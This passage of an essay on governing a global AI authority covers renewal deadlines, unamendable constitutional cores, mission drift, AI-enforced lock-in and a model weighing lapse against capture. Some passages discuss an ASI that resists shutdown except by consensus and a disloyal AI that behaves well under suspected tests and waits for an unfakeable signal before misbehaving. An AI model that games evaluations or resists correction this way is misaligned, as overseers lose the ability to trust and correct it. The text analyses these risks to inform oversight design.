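Every renewal deadline gives the most important members a chance to demand something in return for their consent. One remedy is to let a large majority of members renew the authority. Another is to leave the decision to a chosen group of members, as Finke suggests for moving to the next phase of a treaty. Either rule would stop a small country from blocking renewal until it got what it wanted. It would do less to limit the leverage of the United States or China, since an authority that either of them had abandoned might not be able to control AI.

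A deadline also gives members a reason to prepare for when the agreement ends. Japan's navy began designing the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, while the Washington treaty still limited battleships to 35,000 tons. It started building the ship in 1937, and the finished ship weighed nearly twice the treaty limit. Finke expects AI developers to behave similarly if they are confident that an agreement will end, and suggests that the limits might have to change to allow for this. For example, they could become stricter as the deadline approached.

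Another remedy is to make expiry less attractive to anyone who wants to race. If the authority ran a chip lock like the one Vitalik Buterin proposed, the chips would stop working when the authority expired, so only a country with secret, unlocked chips could gain a head start by blocking renewal.

The opposite problem is that renewal can become automatic. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. For more than four decades, presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. They have a reason to keep doing so, since they hold the emergency powers themselves. An AI authority should therefore have no vote on its own future. Its members could also require an independent report before each renewal. Intelsat's committee had to write a report too, but it was not independent, because the report concerned the committee's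 own future.

Members could also stagger the terms. They might renew the power to inspect data centers in one year, the power to license large training runs five years later, and the power to punish violations five years after that. If each renewal had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing all three powers in one 15-year cycle would be about 0.01%. But the chance of losing at least one would be 14%, and some of these powers are of little use without the others. For example, a ban is hard to enforce without inspections.

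Finally, members can agree on a successor in advance, or at least keep the old authority running until they have one. This was Intelsat's solution, and it is probably the best protection against an accidental gap. But it removes much of the pressure to reach an agreement. Members who benefit from the interim terms can delay for years, and if they delay long enough, the interim authority becomes permanent in practice. To discourage delay, the founders could have the authority continue after its deadline with fewer powers. They would then have to decide which powers it most needs to keep, and whether to exempt those from renewal altogether.

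## The middle view: making only the core permanent

The founders could make a handful of core rules permanent and leave the rest of the authority open to change, instead of exempting whole powers from renewal. Members could replace the staff, change the technical limits and rewrite most of the mandate, but no vote could change the core rules.

Many countries already protect parts of their constitutions with an unamendable clause, which the ordinary amendment procedure may not change. According to Roznai (2017), *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, only 17% of the world's constitutions enacted from 1789 to 1944 had one, compared with 27% of those enacted between 1945 and 1988 and 53% of those enacted between 1989 and 2013. This doesn't show that the clauses work. Many countries adopted them just after a dictatorship, so the figures may reflect what people feared more than how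 effective the clauses are.

### Germany, India and the US Senate

Germany's parliament can change most of the Basic Law with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but no majority can override Article 79(3). That article protects human dignity, democracy, the federal states and the states' part in making laws, according to the English text on Legislationline.

The drafters were thinking of how Hitler had exploited the amendment procedure in 1933, but they didn't expect a clause to stop another dictator. Thomas Dehler, who later became justice minister, said the clause would only deny a dictatorship the "mask of legality". Under Article 146, the Basic Law itself ceases to apply when a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" takes effect.

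India's constitution has no such clause, but its judges found an implied one. In Kesavananda Bharati (1973), the Supreme Court ruled by seven to six that Parliament could not use its amending power to alter the constitution's "basic structure". Parliament soon tested this limit, as the court recounts in *I.R. Coelho (Dead) by LRs. v. State of Tamil Nadu* (2007). In June 1975 a lower court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election for corrupt practices. Parliament amended the constitution to declare the election valid, and the Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment. In 1976 Parliament amended the constitution again to bar courts from questioning any amendment on any ground, and the Supreme Court struck that down in 1980.

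An older and less high-minded example is Article V of the US Constitution, which says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Two delegates proposed this near the end of the 1787 convention, and the others agreed without debate, according to GPO's *Article V Amending the Constitution* (2022). In 1790 the most populous state, Virginia, had about 13 times as many people as the least populous, Delaware. California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, and each still has two senators because any state that would lose from a change can block it.

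Article V also temporarily protected the slave trade. Until 1808, no amendment could affect the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. Congress banned the imports from the first day it was allowed to.

### The people's power to start again

A later law normally overrides an earlier one of the same rank, so it is puzzling that a parliament could be bound by its predecessors. Roznai explains this by distinguishing two powers. The people have the primary power to make a constitution, and a body such as parliament has a secondary power, delegated by the people, to amend it. That body is like a trustee, who may manage the property but must obey the terms of the trust.

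On this theory, an unamendable clause binds the trustee but not the people, who can always make a new constitution. Roznai therefore sees these clauses as protecting the people's founding power from politicians who would exercise it in the people's name.

This is hard to apply to an AI authority, since the world's people have never founded anything together. The authority's founders would be governments, perhaps only a few of them. Roznai argues that an amendment can't make itself unamendable, because only a higher power can limit a lower one. By the same reasoning, governments that wrote a permanent core into a treaty would have no obvious right to bind later governments, because those would have the same rank. A worldwide referendum might give the core a better claim to permanence, though people not yet born couldn't vote in it.

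### How protected clauses fail

Most unamendable clauses don't protect themselves from amendment, so a parliament can repeal the clause first and then change whatever it protected. Portugal's constitution of 1976, written after a left-wing revolution, put 15 principles beyond amendment, including collective ownership of the main means of production. This became awkward after Portugal joined the European Communities in 1986. In 1989 parliament amended the list, and nobody asked the constitutional court to review the change.

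Roznai thinks this kind of maneuver may amount to a "fraud upon the constitution". He wants judges to treat every unamendable clause as protecting itself from amendment, and advises drafters to say so explicitly. But the loophole was arguably useful in Portugal, where people who wanted a market economy would otherwise have needed a whole new constitution.

Courts can also remove the protection. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to a single four-year term and made that limit unamendable. Anyone who tried to change it would be removed from office and banned for ten years. In 2009 soldiers put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica. Congress justified his removal by saying that his push for a new constitution had violated this rule.

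Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, reports that Congress illegally replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber in late 2012. In April 2015 the new chamber threw out the term limit, partly on the grounds that it violated voters' freedom of choice. Many of the politicians who had defended the limit against Zelaya now wanted it gone. Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led Congress when it replaced the judges, won a second term as president in 2017.

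The chamber adapted the idea that judges may protect a constitution's core from amendments, and used it to strike down part of the original core. In *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?*, Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019) predict that more courts will start striking down original provisions.

A leader who can't get around the core may replace the entire constitution. Niger's constitution also had an unamendable limit on presidential terms. In May 2009, as Landau and colleagues note, the country's constitutional court ruled against a referendum that would have kept President Mamadou Tandja in office for three extra years. Tandja dissolved the court, held a referendum anyway and got a new constitution. The army overthrew him the following February.

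The worst failure is a clause that works but protects something terrible. In February 1861, with Southern states leaving the Union over slavery, Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio proposed an amendment to keep them in. It would have banned any future amendment that let Congress abolish or interfere with slavery in the states. The House passed it by 133 to 65, and the Senate passed it by 24 to 12, exactly the two-thirds required, according to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020). Ohio and Maryland ratified it, but the Civil War began before enough other states could. In December 1865, the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

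Corwin meant his amendment to be unamendable, according to DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site. Roznai thinks a later amendment could have repealed it anyway. Two-thirds of each house of Congress were willing to protect slavery forever in the hope of preventing a war. Governments founding an AI authority to prevent a catastrophe would also be under pressure to accept whatever a reluctant power demanded.

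### What to put in the core

The core of an AI authority might contain four rules:

1. Nobody may build certain specified kinds of AI.
2. The authority may inspect any place where someone could be building them.
3. The authority may not use its powers for anything else.
4. People have a right to review the authority at regular intervals.

One way to test each rule is to ask whether later generations could have a good reason to change it.

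Later generations could easily have a good reason to change the ban. They might learn to build the forbidden AI safely, or need it to deal with some other danger. A technical definition of the forbidden AI would also go out of date, as limits on computing power already have. The founders could instead ban "AI that people cannot control", which would age better, but then somebody would have to decide whether a system that people can switch off but can't understand is under control.

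A permanent power to inspect could become much more intrusive as AI changes. At present, inspectors could concentrate on large data centers, but if dangerous AI could one day run on a home computer, the same rule would let them search every home on Earth. People living then might reasonably accept some risk to avoid the searches, or they might decide that the searches were worth it. The founders can't make that choice for them, because they don't know how dangerous the AI will be or how intrusive the searches would be.

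The third rule does better. If later generations wanted inspectors to look for engineered viruses as well, they could set up another body to do it, though that would take time and money. The rule could be disastrous only in an unusual case, for example if the authority had the only AI capable of stopping a pandemic and the core forbade it to help.

The right of review is the hardest to justify giving up, because people who were happy with the authority could hold the review and change nothing. Popper wanted to protect a similar right, people's power to dismiss their government. However, the founders would have to decide what a review could do. If it could abolish the authority, only the right to abolish it would be permanent. If it could change everything except the core, people who had come to think the ban was a mistake could not lift it.

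So the rules that restrain the authority pass the test best, while those that protect people from AI do worse. A core chosen this way would reassure people who fear a world tyranny. It would do much less for those who fear a lapse, because a later vote could still end the ban and the inspections. They could reply that the test is unfair, since later generations might also lift the ban for a bad reason and not survive to regret it. This reply is strong if the forbidden AI would probably kill everyone, but it doesn't help anyone write a definition that will last.

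A short core is also less likely to contain a rule that becomes harmful. Suppose each rule has an independent 5% chance per century of becoming harmful. Over 1,000 years, the chance that at least one does is 40% for a core with one rule, 87% with four rules, and over 99.9% with 15, as in Portugal.

### The night watchman

The American philosopher Robert Nozick popularized the idea of a "night-watchman state", which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) proposes a global version run by an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The proposal makes the huge assumption that people have already learned how to make such a system reliably do what they intend.

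The watchman would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences that might defeat it. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. It would leave ordinary crime to national governments. It would also keep improving itself so that it could safely allow other AI systems to become more capable.

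Neyman doesn't want the watchman to be permanent. It would keep the peace while people worked out what to do next, and the major powers could agree by consensus to amend its duties or retire it. But it would resist any other attempt to change it or shut it down.

If retiring the watchman required consensus, a single power could keep it in place. One reader pointed out that the terms countries could agree on for retiring it would depend on what happened if they failed to agree. Today countries can go to war as a last resort, but the watchman would prevent that. A country that did well under the existing arrangement could therefore refuse every offer, and the others would have no way to force it to negotiate.

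Even this minimal core quickly gains more duties. Neyman would also have the watchman stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, prevent AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent, and block extortion in negotiations. Each of these duties has a sensible purpose, but together they would give the watchman many more reasons to intervene, and another reader objected that they would make governments less willing to accept the plan.

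The major powers would have to agree on these duties before anyone built the watchman. Neyman suggests that China might insist on an exception allowing it to invade Taiwan, and that accepting this would be sad but perhaps necessary. Taiwan's 23 million people would then be in roughly the same position as the people Corwin's amendment would have kept enslaved, because others would have bargained away their protection to keep the peace.

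### Who decides what the core means

One of Neyman's readers asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. China would call this law enforcement, while Taiwan would call it an invasion. A rule against invasion doesn't settle whether this is an invasion, so whoever interprets the rule would decide.

Human judges could do this. The Indian judges were able to resist Indira Gandhi partly because nobody had written down exactly what the basic structure included. But the Honduran judges had a lot of freedom too, and they used it to abolish a clear rule. How an AI authority's court ruled would therefore depend heavily on who appointed the judges and who could dismiss them. If the United States and China each chose half the judges, the two countries could paralyze the court or agree to ignore everyone else.

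Neyman also considers leaving the interpretation to the AI. It could simulate a chosen panel of people and do what they would have agreed on, or work out a fair bargain between the world's powers, weighted by their strength. A legislature couldn't pack a simulated panel the way Honduras's Congress packed the court. But a panel that reflected the views of people in 2030 might still be applying those views in 2230. The bargain would adapt as countries gained or lost power, but it would always favor the stronger ones.

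He also suggests separating the jobs. One AI system would choose an action, another would check that the action was within the rules, and a third would carry it out. This would help protect against a mistake by one system. But if the same developers trained all three systems, the systems might all misread the core in the same way.

### A core that nobody could overthrow

The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen accepted that a law could declare itself unamendable, but thought it would still lose its validity if it stopped being effective. Dehler's "mask of legality" therefore matters, because judges, officials and soldiers may refuse to obey a new ruler who has obviously broken the law.

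An AI that enforced the core wouldn't need those people. It could reject a two-step repeal of the protection, ignore a packed court and prevent anyone from adopting a new constitution. This would have saved the limits on presidential terms in Honduras and Niger, but it would also have kept Portugal committed to collective ownership. If the states had ratified Corwin's amendment and an AI had enforced it, abolitionists might have been unable to win, even by war.

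The most important difference between a national constitution and a core enforced by AI is that the AI might be able to stop people from replacing the core. Roznai can defend unamendable clauses as democratic because the people can still write a new constitution. If an AI could prevent that, his defense would no longer apply.

The founders could include a clause like Germany's Article 146, so that the core would end when the world's people freely chose to replace it. Someone would then have to decide whether the choice was free. If the AI decided, it would make the final decision on its own removal. A precise condition would leave less to the AI's judgment. For example, the core might end if countries with two-thirds of the world's population voted against it twice, ten years apart, with national officials counting paper ballots. But a dictator could rig the vote in a large country, and ten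 years would be a long wait if the core had gone badly wrong.

They could also copy the 1808 rule and entrench the core for 20 years, so a mistake would last a generation at most. After that, the core would need renewal like any other temporary arrangement.

Or they could leave enforcement to people, who would be able to refuse. The core would then be only as permanent as Germany's.

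## Whether long-lived institutions keep to their purpose

People who have to enforce a permanent core might one day refuse. Probably more often, though, people keep working at an institution that has slowly stopped doing what its founders wanted. This is called mission drift, and unlike a takeover, it can happen without anyone planning it. After 200 years of drift, a permanent AI authority might still have its headquarters, budget and inspectors but no longer protect anyone.

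### How institutions drift

Institutions sometimes change their purpose because they have achieved the original one. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. In *The Volunteers* (1957), a study of the foundation's volunteers, the sociologist David Sills expected it to find a new goal instead of closing, partly because many volunteers already valued it for more than its work on polio. The foundation turned to birth defects in 1958 and still exists as the March of Dimes.

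A goal can also become obsolete. Governments created the World Bank to pay for reconstruction after the Second World War, but the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for Europe, soon took over most of that job. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) describes how the Bank spent the 1950s making a narrow range of loans, mainly for infrastructure and energy, before George Woods, its president from 1963 to 1968, turned it into a development institution. When Marshall aid ended, the members of the organization that had coordinated it in Europe kept meeting but achieved little, and in 1961 they turned the organization into the OECD, which collects data and coordinates economic policy.

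In these cases the new work was useful. A successful AI authority would have more trouble keeping to its purpose, because it would seem to have nothing to do. Inspectors who had found no serious violation in thirty years might stop looking carefully, which would weaken the protection. They might also look for something else to police, and then the authority's powers would grow.

Institutions can also drift from their purpose because they depend on funders. Donors earmark much of the World Health Organization's money for particular programs, so its spending partly follows their priorities. A country that paid a third of an AI authority's budget might get gentler inspections without asking for a change in the rules. The founders could prevent this by giving the authority its own income, such as a fee on AI chips, but its members would then lose one of their few ways to restrain it.

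Staff interests can also pull an institution away from its purpose. Barnett and Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) describes the familiar theory that departments bargain over turf, budgets and staff, and reach decisions that suit one department but harm the organization's overall goals. In *Hypocrisy Trap* (2008), the political scientist Catherine Weaver traces the gap between what the World Bank says and what it does to conflicting demands from outside and habits within it. Bank staff got ahead by getting loans approved, so they had less reason to care whether the projects worked. If an AI authority promoted inspectors for the number of sites they visited, they would probably make many short visits.

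Barnett and Finnemore are more interested in how institutions can stray from their purpose without anyone being selfish. Bureaucracies use standard rules because rules make complicated work predictable, but the staff can come to treat the rules as the purpose. One observer noticed that the World Bank kept collecting its usual data and chose development goals to fit them, instead of choosing the goals first and then collecting the data it needed.

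United Nations officials similarly came to treat an election as the sign that a mission in a war-torn country had succeeded, and sometimes held one even when the evidence suggested it was too early. In Bosnia, elections ratified the results of the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent. An AI authority that had spent decades counting chips might likewise keep counting them after the danger came from something else.

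Institutions can also gradually stop enforcing their own rules. Sociologists call this the "normalization of deviance", a term from Diane Vaughan's research on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers knew that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights. Each shuttle returned safely, so managers came to accept the damage as normal, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven people died. If the authority's inspectors let a laboratory exceed a limit by 5% and nothing happened, they would have the same bad reason to allow 10% the next time.

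Barnett and Finnemore expect these problems to be worse where an organization has a vague mission, strong professional cultures and weak feedback from the outside world. This is only a tendency, and many bureaucracies do their jobs well. But weak feedback would be a serious problem for an AI authority. If a fire brigade drifts from its purpose, the damage is soon visible, whereas an AI authority might drift for decades before anyone built the system it was supposed to stop.

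### How many organizations survive, and in what condition

Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded 561 international organizations that had at least three members and a permanent secretariat. By 2015, 218 of these, or 39%, no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average. The rate at which organizations ended was highest around the world wars and reached 29% during the 1940s.

These figures overstate how fragile international cooperation is, because they count replacements and mergers as deaths. The League of Nations counts as a death, for example, even though the United Nations took over from it. Important organizations also survive more often than obscure ones. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found only 21 major organizations that had died since 1815.

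An AI authority would be global and technical, two features associated with survival, but it would also be a security organization. Organizations open to the whole world have lasted longer than regional ones, and technical and scientific bodies have lasted longer than most. Security organizations have been more likely to close for good, often because a change in world politics removed the reason for them.

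Survival is a low standard, since an organization can exist without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured this for 70 organizations that promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. Gray predicted how much the members would trade with each other from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they shared a language, a border or a colonial past. The comparison with their actual trade gave three categories:

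| Category | Still active? | Trade among members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | Yes | At least as much as predicted | About 52% |
| "Zombie" | Yes | Less than predicted | Nearly 38% |
| Dead | No | Not considered | About 10% |

So among the organizations that were still active, roughly two in five were not achieving even this modest result.

The measure is crude, because trade depends on much more than a secretariat's work. It also misses organizations that succeed at something else. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, made little progress on trade but began sending peacekeepers to Liberia in 1990, and many people now consider its peacekeeping system the best in Africa. This mission drift probably left West Africa better off, but any country that had counted on freer trade didn't get it.

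Some dormant organizations become active again. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 and didn't meet in full again until 2012. Gray points out that dormancy can be useful because it cheaply preserves an organization's legal authority and experience until governments want them. But eighteen years of dormancy would be a lapse for an AI authority, and might even be worse than closing it openly, because governments that believed it was still working would see no need to replace it.

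According to Gray, good staff with the freedom to make policy keep an organization alive. The Caribbean trade organization CARICOM put its headquarters in Georgetown when Guyana was fairly prosperous. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the Western Hemisphere, violent crime rose in the capital, and CARICOM had trouble filling its senior posts, a problem its founders could not have prevented by writing a better mandate.

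The finding about freedom complicates the design of a permanent authority. Staff who are free from political interference can do their jobs better, but they can also follow their own habits and interests for longer before anyone stops them. Governments can cut the budget of an ordinary organization that strays from its purpose, but they might not be able to do this to a permanent one.

### How long constitutions last

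National constitutions are a closer comparison in one respect, because their drafters usually mean them to last indefinitely. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tracked 792 constitutional systems in independent countries since 1789 in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007). They counted a constitution as dead if a government suspended it, or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. Half were dead by about age 18, and only 19% were left at age 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years.

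*Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009) includes a passage from the book in which a constitution's yearly risk of death rises until it is about 15 years old and then declines. (The passage gives a peak of 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions, which seems too low, since at that rate about 60% would survive 19 years.) An authority that got through its first few decades might therefore be less likely to end afterward. But few constitutions are old enough to show what happens over several centuries.

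A constitution's design appears to strongly affect how long it lasts. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's formal rules to estimate how easy it was to amend. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder to amend. Having a court that could review laws against the constitution cut the risk of a constitution ending by more than 40%, while a coup roughly doubled that risk.

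Some of this link may not be causal, since calm countries may be more willing to adopt flexible rules. But the proposed explanation is plausible. A president who wants another term can amend a flexible constitution but has to replace a rigid one. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina amended the rules on re-election. Hugo Chávez, facing opposition in Venezuela's legislature, replaced the constitution in 1999.

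It is hard for a charter to both last and keep its original purpose. A flexible charter survives by changing, so an authority could last for centuries under the same name while amendments removed most of what it was created to do. A rigid charter keeps its wording, but people are more likely to abandon it. Even a charter that survives unchanged may have little effect. Elkins and colleagues note that Mexico's 1917 constitution was progressive for its time but didn't produce real political competition until after amendments in the 1990s.

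### How AI could keep an institution faithful

Nothing in these records suggests that people could keep an organization working on one task for a thousand years. The central claim of *AGI and Lock-in* is that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The institution would begin by storing its goal exactly. A written charter leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented after their deaths. But an AI system could discuss the mandate with the founders at length, including hundreds of unusual cases, and later generations could ask that same system what the founders would have wanted.

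Computers can preserve such a system almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has an independent 1% chance of damage before the next check. The chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. The institution could also spread its copies around the world so that no single earthquake or fire could destroy them all.

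Exact storage isn't enough, because the systems that do the daily work have to learn about new chips, new laboratories and new ways to cheat. In people, values are mixed up with habits and beliefs, so learning can change them. If AI systems are similar, an inspector that had worked for forty years might no longer want what it wanted at the start. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several remedies:

- Reset the working systems often to a version that has passed thorough tests.
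- Start a fresh copy of the original to judge any difficult new case. Better still, start many copies, give each a different summary of the facts, and let them compare their conclusions.
- Have copies that know less about a case supervise those that know more, and stop them from doing anything catastrophic.
- Take a majority vote, which removes random errors. If each of 11 copies independently has a 5% chance of making the wrong decision, a majority will be wrong only about six times in a million.

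Finally, the institution would have to defeat its rivals. If it already had overwhelming military and economic power, it could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people and use them to watch anyone who might be dangerous. It would mainly need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or escaping into space to start one there. It might also need to ban AI better than its own. A global AI authority would have that job from the start, so its ordinary duties would help keep it in power.

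If certain arguments reliably change the systems' conclusions, the institution could forbid the systems to consider them, or stop people from doing philosophy at all. At the extreme, it could halt technology and social change so that no new dilemma ever arose. These measures would protect the mandate partly by preventing anyone from discovering that it was wrong, and the resulting stagnation could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

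### What the argument assumes

*AGI and Lock-in* is about what is feasible, and it doesn't predict that anyone will build such an institution. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and an institution that starts with uncontested dominance, for example because most of the world's major powers agreed to this.

The biggest assumption is that people can align AI, which means making it reliably pursue the goals they intend. Nobody has solved this problem, as the document acknowledges, but it predicts that people could eventually solve a fairly easy version, which is all the institution would need. The institution's AI would not have to be superhuman, and it could be slow and expensive if the institution had banned competitors. It also wouldn't have to decide every borderline case as the founders would, as long as it stopped the worst abuses.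 This is still one of the parts of the argument that the document presents with less confidence, because it can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

All the remedies depend on the original system being sound. If it has a hidden flaw, error correction will preserve the flaw, and every reset will restore it. Voting won't help either, because all 11 copies will make the same mistake. The calculation about voting applies only when the copies make errors independently.

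A faithful authority also wouldn't be available in the years when people might need it most. The strongest reason to create an AI authority soon is that people don't know how to control very capable AI. Until they do, they can't trust AI to keep the authority faithful, so it has to rely on people, who drift from its purpose. Once people can build AI that stays loyal for a million years, one of the main dangers that justified the authority will be much smaller. A faithful authority could still be useful against other dangers, such as criminals who use obedient AI to design viruses.

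### Whether tests can show lasting loyalty

Before handing an authority to an AI, people would want evidence that the AI was loyal. They could test it in simulated crises, but a disloyal system that recognized a test could behave well until the test was over.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives two main answers. First, testers who are at least as capable as the system should be able to spot whatever might reveal a test, and design situations that the system can't distinguish from real use. Second, they could use tools that read its internal computations. Signs that it was trying to work out whether it was being tested would be a "red flag". The testers might also be able to alter its beliefs directly, to see what it would do if it were sure that nobody was testing it.

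Testers don't always succeed in hiding the test. Some leading models have said during safety tests that they thought they were being tested, and a model could also suspect this without saying so.

Many test scenarios look artificial, and even a perfectly honest system might notice, so suspicion doesn't make a system disloyal. But good behavior from a system that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

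Suppose testers think a system is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal, and a disloyal one misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. If a disloyal system would suspect 95% of tests, passing one test raises the probability that the system is loyal from 50% to 51%. Passing 100 independent tests would raise it to about 99%, because a disloyal system would probably have misbehaved in at least one. But if a disloyal system would suspect 99.9% of tests, passing 100 would raise the probability only to about 52%. Testing can still work if some tests go unnoticed, but it gets much weaker as systems get better at recognizing them.

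Constant suspicion might keep a system honest in ordinary decisions, because any real crisis could be a test and misbehaving would never be safe. However, the system could wait for a signal that testers can't fake. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but may be too hard for the testers to find. It suggests putting the system under supervision whenever such an unprecedented signal appears, but that requires supervisors who are loyal themselves.

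Even accurate test results cover a short time, because developers can observe a model for months but usually replace it after that. Nobody has watched an AI system pursue the same goal for twenty years, let alone a thousand. Frequent resets would make short tests more relevant, because no copy would run for very long, but the world around it would keep changing.

### Being faithful to a bad mandate

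In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house could be punished by hanging. Many juries avoided this by valuing the goods at 39 shillings, even when they were plainly worth more. The jurors were not following the law, and most people today would say they were right. If the jurors had been AI systems that strictly applied the statute, those thieves would have been sentenced to hang.

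Drift has often softened bad rules in this way, long before anyone repealed them. Caplan describes drift on a much larger scale in totalitarian regimes, where later leaders lose faith in the founder's cause. An institution built as *AGI and Lock-in* describes could prevent that loss of faith, and so remove one of the main ways tyrannies end.

Suppose an authority run by people has a 1% chance each year of permanently abandoning its original mandate. It would have about a 37% chance of still following that mandate after 100 years, and about a 0.004% chance after 1,000 years. By then, the protection from a right mandate or the harm from a wrong one would almost certainly have ended. An AI system that never drifted would preserve that protection or harm, so the more reliably an institution keeps to its first mandate, the more it matters whether that mandate was right.

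Drift isn't a reliable way to fix mistakes, though. The English jurors could see the person who might hang. Staff at an AI authority could see the patients waiting for a medicine that a ban had delayed, but not the people the ban had saved. Their sympathy would tend to make them lenient, which would help if the ban was too strict and could be fatal if it wasn't. Other pressures, such as the wish for a bigger budget, might make them expand the authority whether or not it needed more power.

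People might get some of the benefit of an exact memory without having to obey it. The founders could store an AI system that understood the purpose they intended for the authority, and every ten years people could ask it whether the authority was still serving that purpose. It could point out that inspectors had started to ignore small violations or had taken on work nobody intended. People would then decide whether to return to the original purpose or openly adopt the new one. The system would need to be trustworthy, but people could survive its mistakes more easily if it only advised them than if it ruled them.

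## Weighing the risk of lapse against the risk of capture

People can survive a bad adviser more easily than a bad ruler, but they are also in danger whenever nobody protects them. A simple model can compare the two dangers, and readers who disagree with the result can see which assumption to dispute.

### One formula for both dangers

The model has five inputs, and measures time in centuries:

- **r** is the added rate of existential catastrophe while protection is missing.
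- **L** is the number of lapses per century.
- **D** is the average length of a lapse.
- **c** is the rate at which an authority turns bad, for whatever reason.
- **u** is the chance that people can't in fact remove a bad authority, even though they have the right to.

A permanent authority never lapses, so r doesn't matter. But an authority that turns bad will also be permanent, so humanity loses its future at rate c.

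A removable authority can fail in two ways. It can lapse, which leaves the world unprotected for about L × D of each century and raises the rate of catastrophe by r during that time. It can also turn bad, which happens at rate c, and in a fraction u of those cases nobody can remove it. The total risk from both is L × D × r + c × u.

Both authorities also face some risk that even a good one couldn't prevent. It is the same for both, so it cancels. Permanence is better when c is less than L × D × r + c × u, or, after subtracting c × u from both sides, when

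L × D × r > c × (1 − u)

The left side is the danger from lapses, and the right side is the danger from bad authorities that people could have removed if they had kept the right to. If u is 1, the right side is zero because nobody could use that right. So a person who expects any AI authority to become irremovable, whatever its charter says, has no reason in this model to prefer a charter that allows removal.

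### A worked example

Suppose a removable authority lapses once a century, for ten years each time (L = 1, D = 0.1). Either kind of authority turns bad at a rate of 0.05 per century, and people fail to remove a bad removable one a fifth of the time (u = 0.2). The right side of the formula is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04.

| | L × D × r | c × (1 − u) | Better authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Removable |
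| r = 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Permanent |

A rate of 0.2 means about an 18% chance of catastrophe in a century without protection, and a rate of 1 means about 63%. The two authorities are equally good when the rate r is 0.4, which means a 33% chance.

The gap grows over time. If we leave aside the risk common to both authorities, humanity would have a 61% chance of still having a good future after 1,000 years under the permanent one. Under the removable one, the chance would be 74% if r is 0.2 and 33% if r is 1.

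These inputs are illustrative. They show how the answer depends on r, but they are not estimates.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts no loss from a tyranny that people later end. In the example, the removable authority would produce one such tyranny about every 2,500 years, and each might kill millions of people before it fell. Counting those deaths would strengthen the case for permanence a little, though they would be a much smaller loss than the whole future.

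In the model, both authorities also have the same chance of turning bad. If permanence changes that chance, the right side becomes the permanent authority's chance minus u times the removable authority's chance. Suppose permanence makes the authority more tempting to capture and doubles its chance of turning bad to 0.10. The right side rises to 0.09, and permanence is better only if r is above 0.9. If permanence instead protects the founders' safeguards and cuts the chance to 0.03, the right side falls to 0.02, and permanence is better if r is above 0.2.

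Like other security organizations, an AI authority would probably be at greatest risk of collapse during a political upheaval, when the great powers were most afraid of each other and most eager to race. The value of r should therefore reflect the danger during a crisis, which may be much higher than in an average year.

Finally, the rates can change. Suppose r is 1 for two centuries, then drops to 0.1 and stays there. The permanent authority does better at first, with a 90% chance of a good future after 200 years, compared with 80% for the removable one. But it keeps running the same risk of tyranny after the danger from lapses has mostly gone. The removable authority catches up after 600 years and then stays ahead.

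### How dangerous a lapse would be

Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six for all existential risks included one in ten from AI. Later surveys show how little people agree.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median changed little with the wording of the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it was 5% for three of the four versions and 10% for the other.

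Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 AI models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the result shouldn't be treated as agreement from 241 more experts.

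A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly reworded version of the question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

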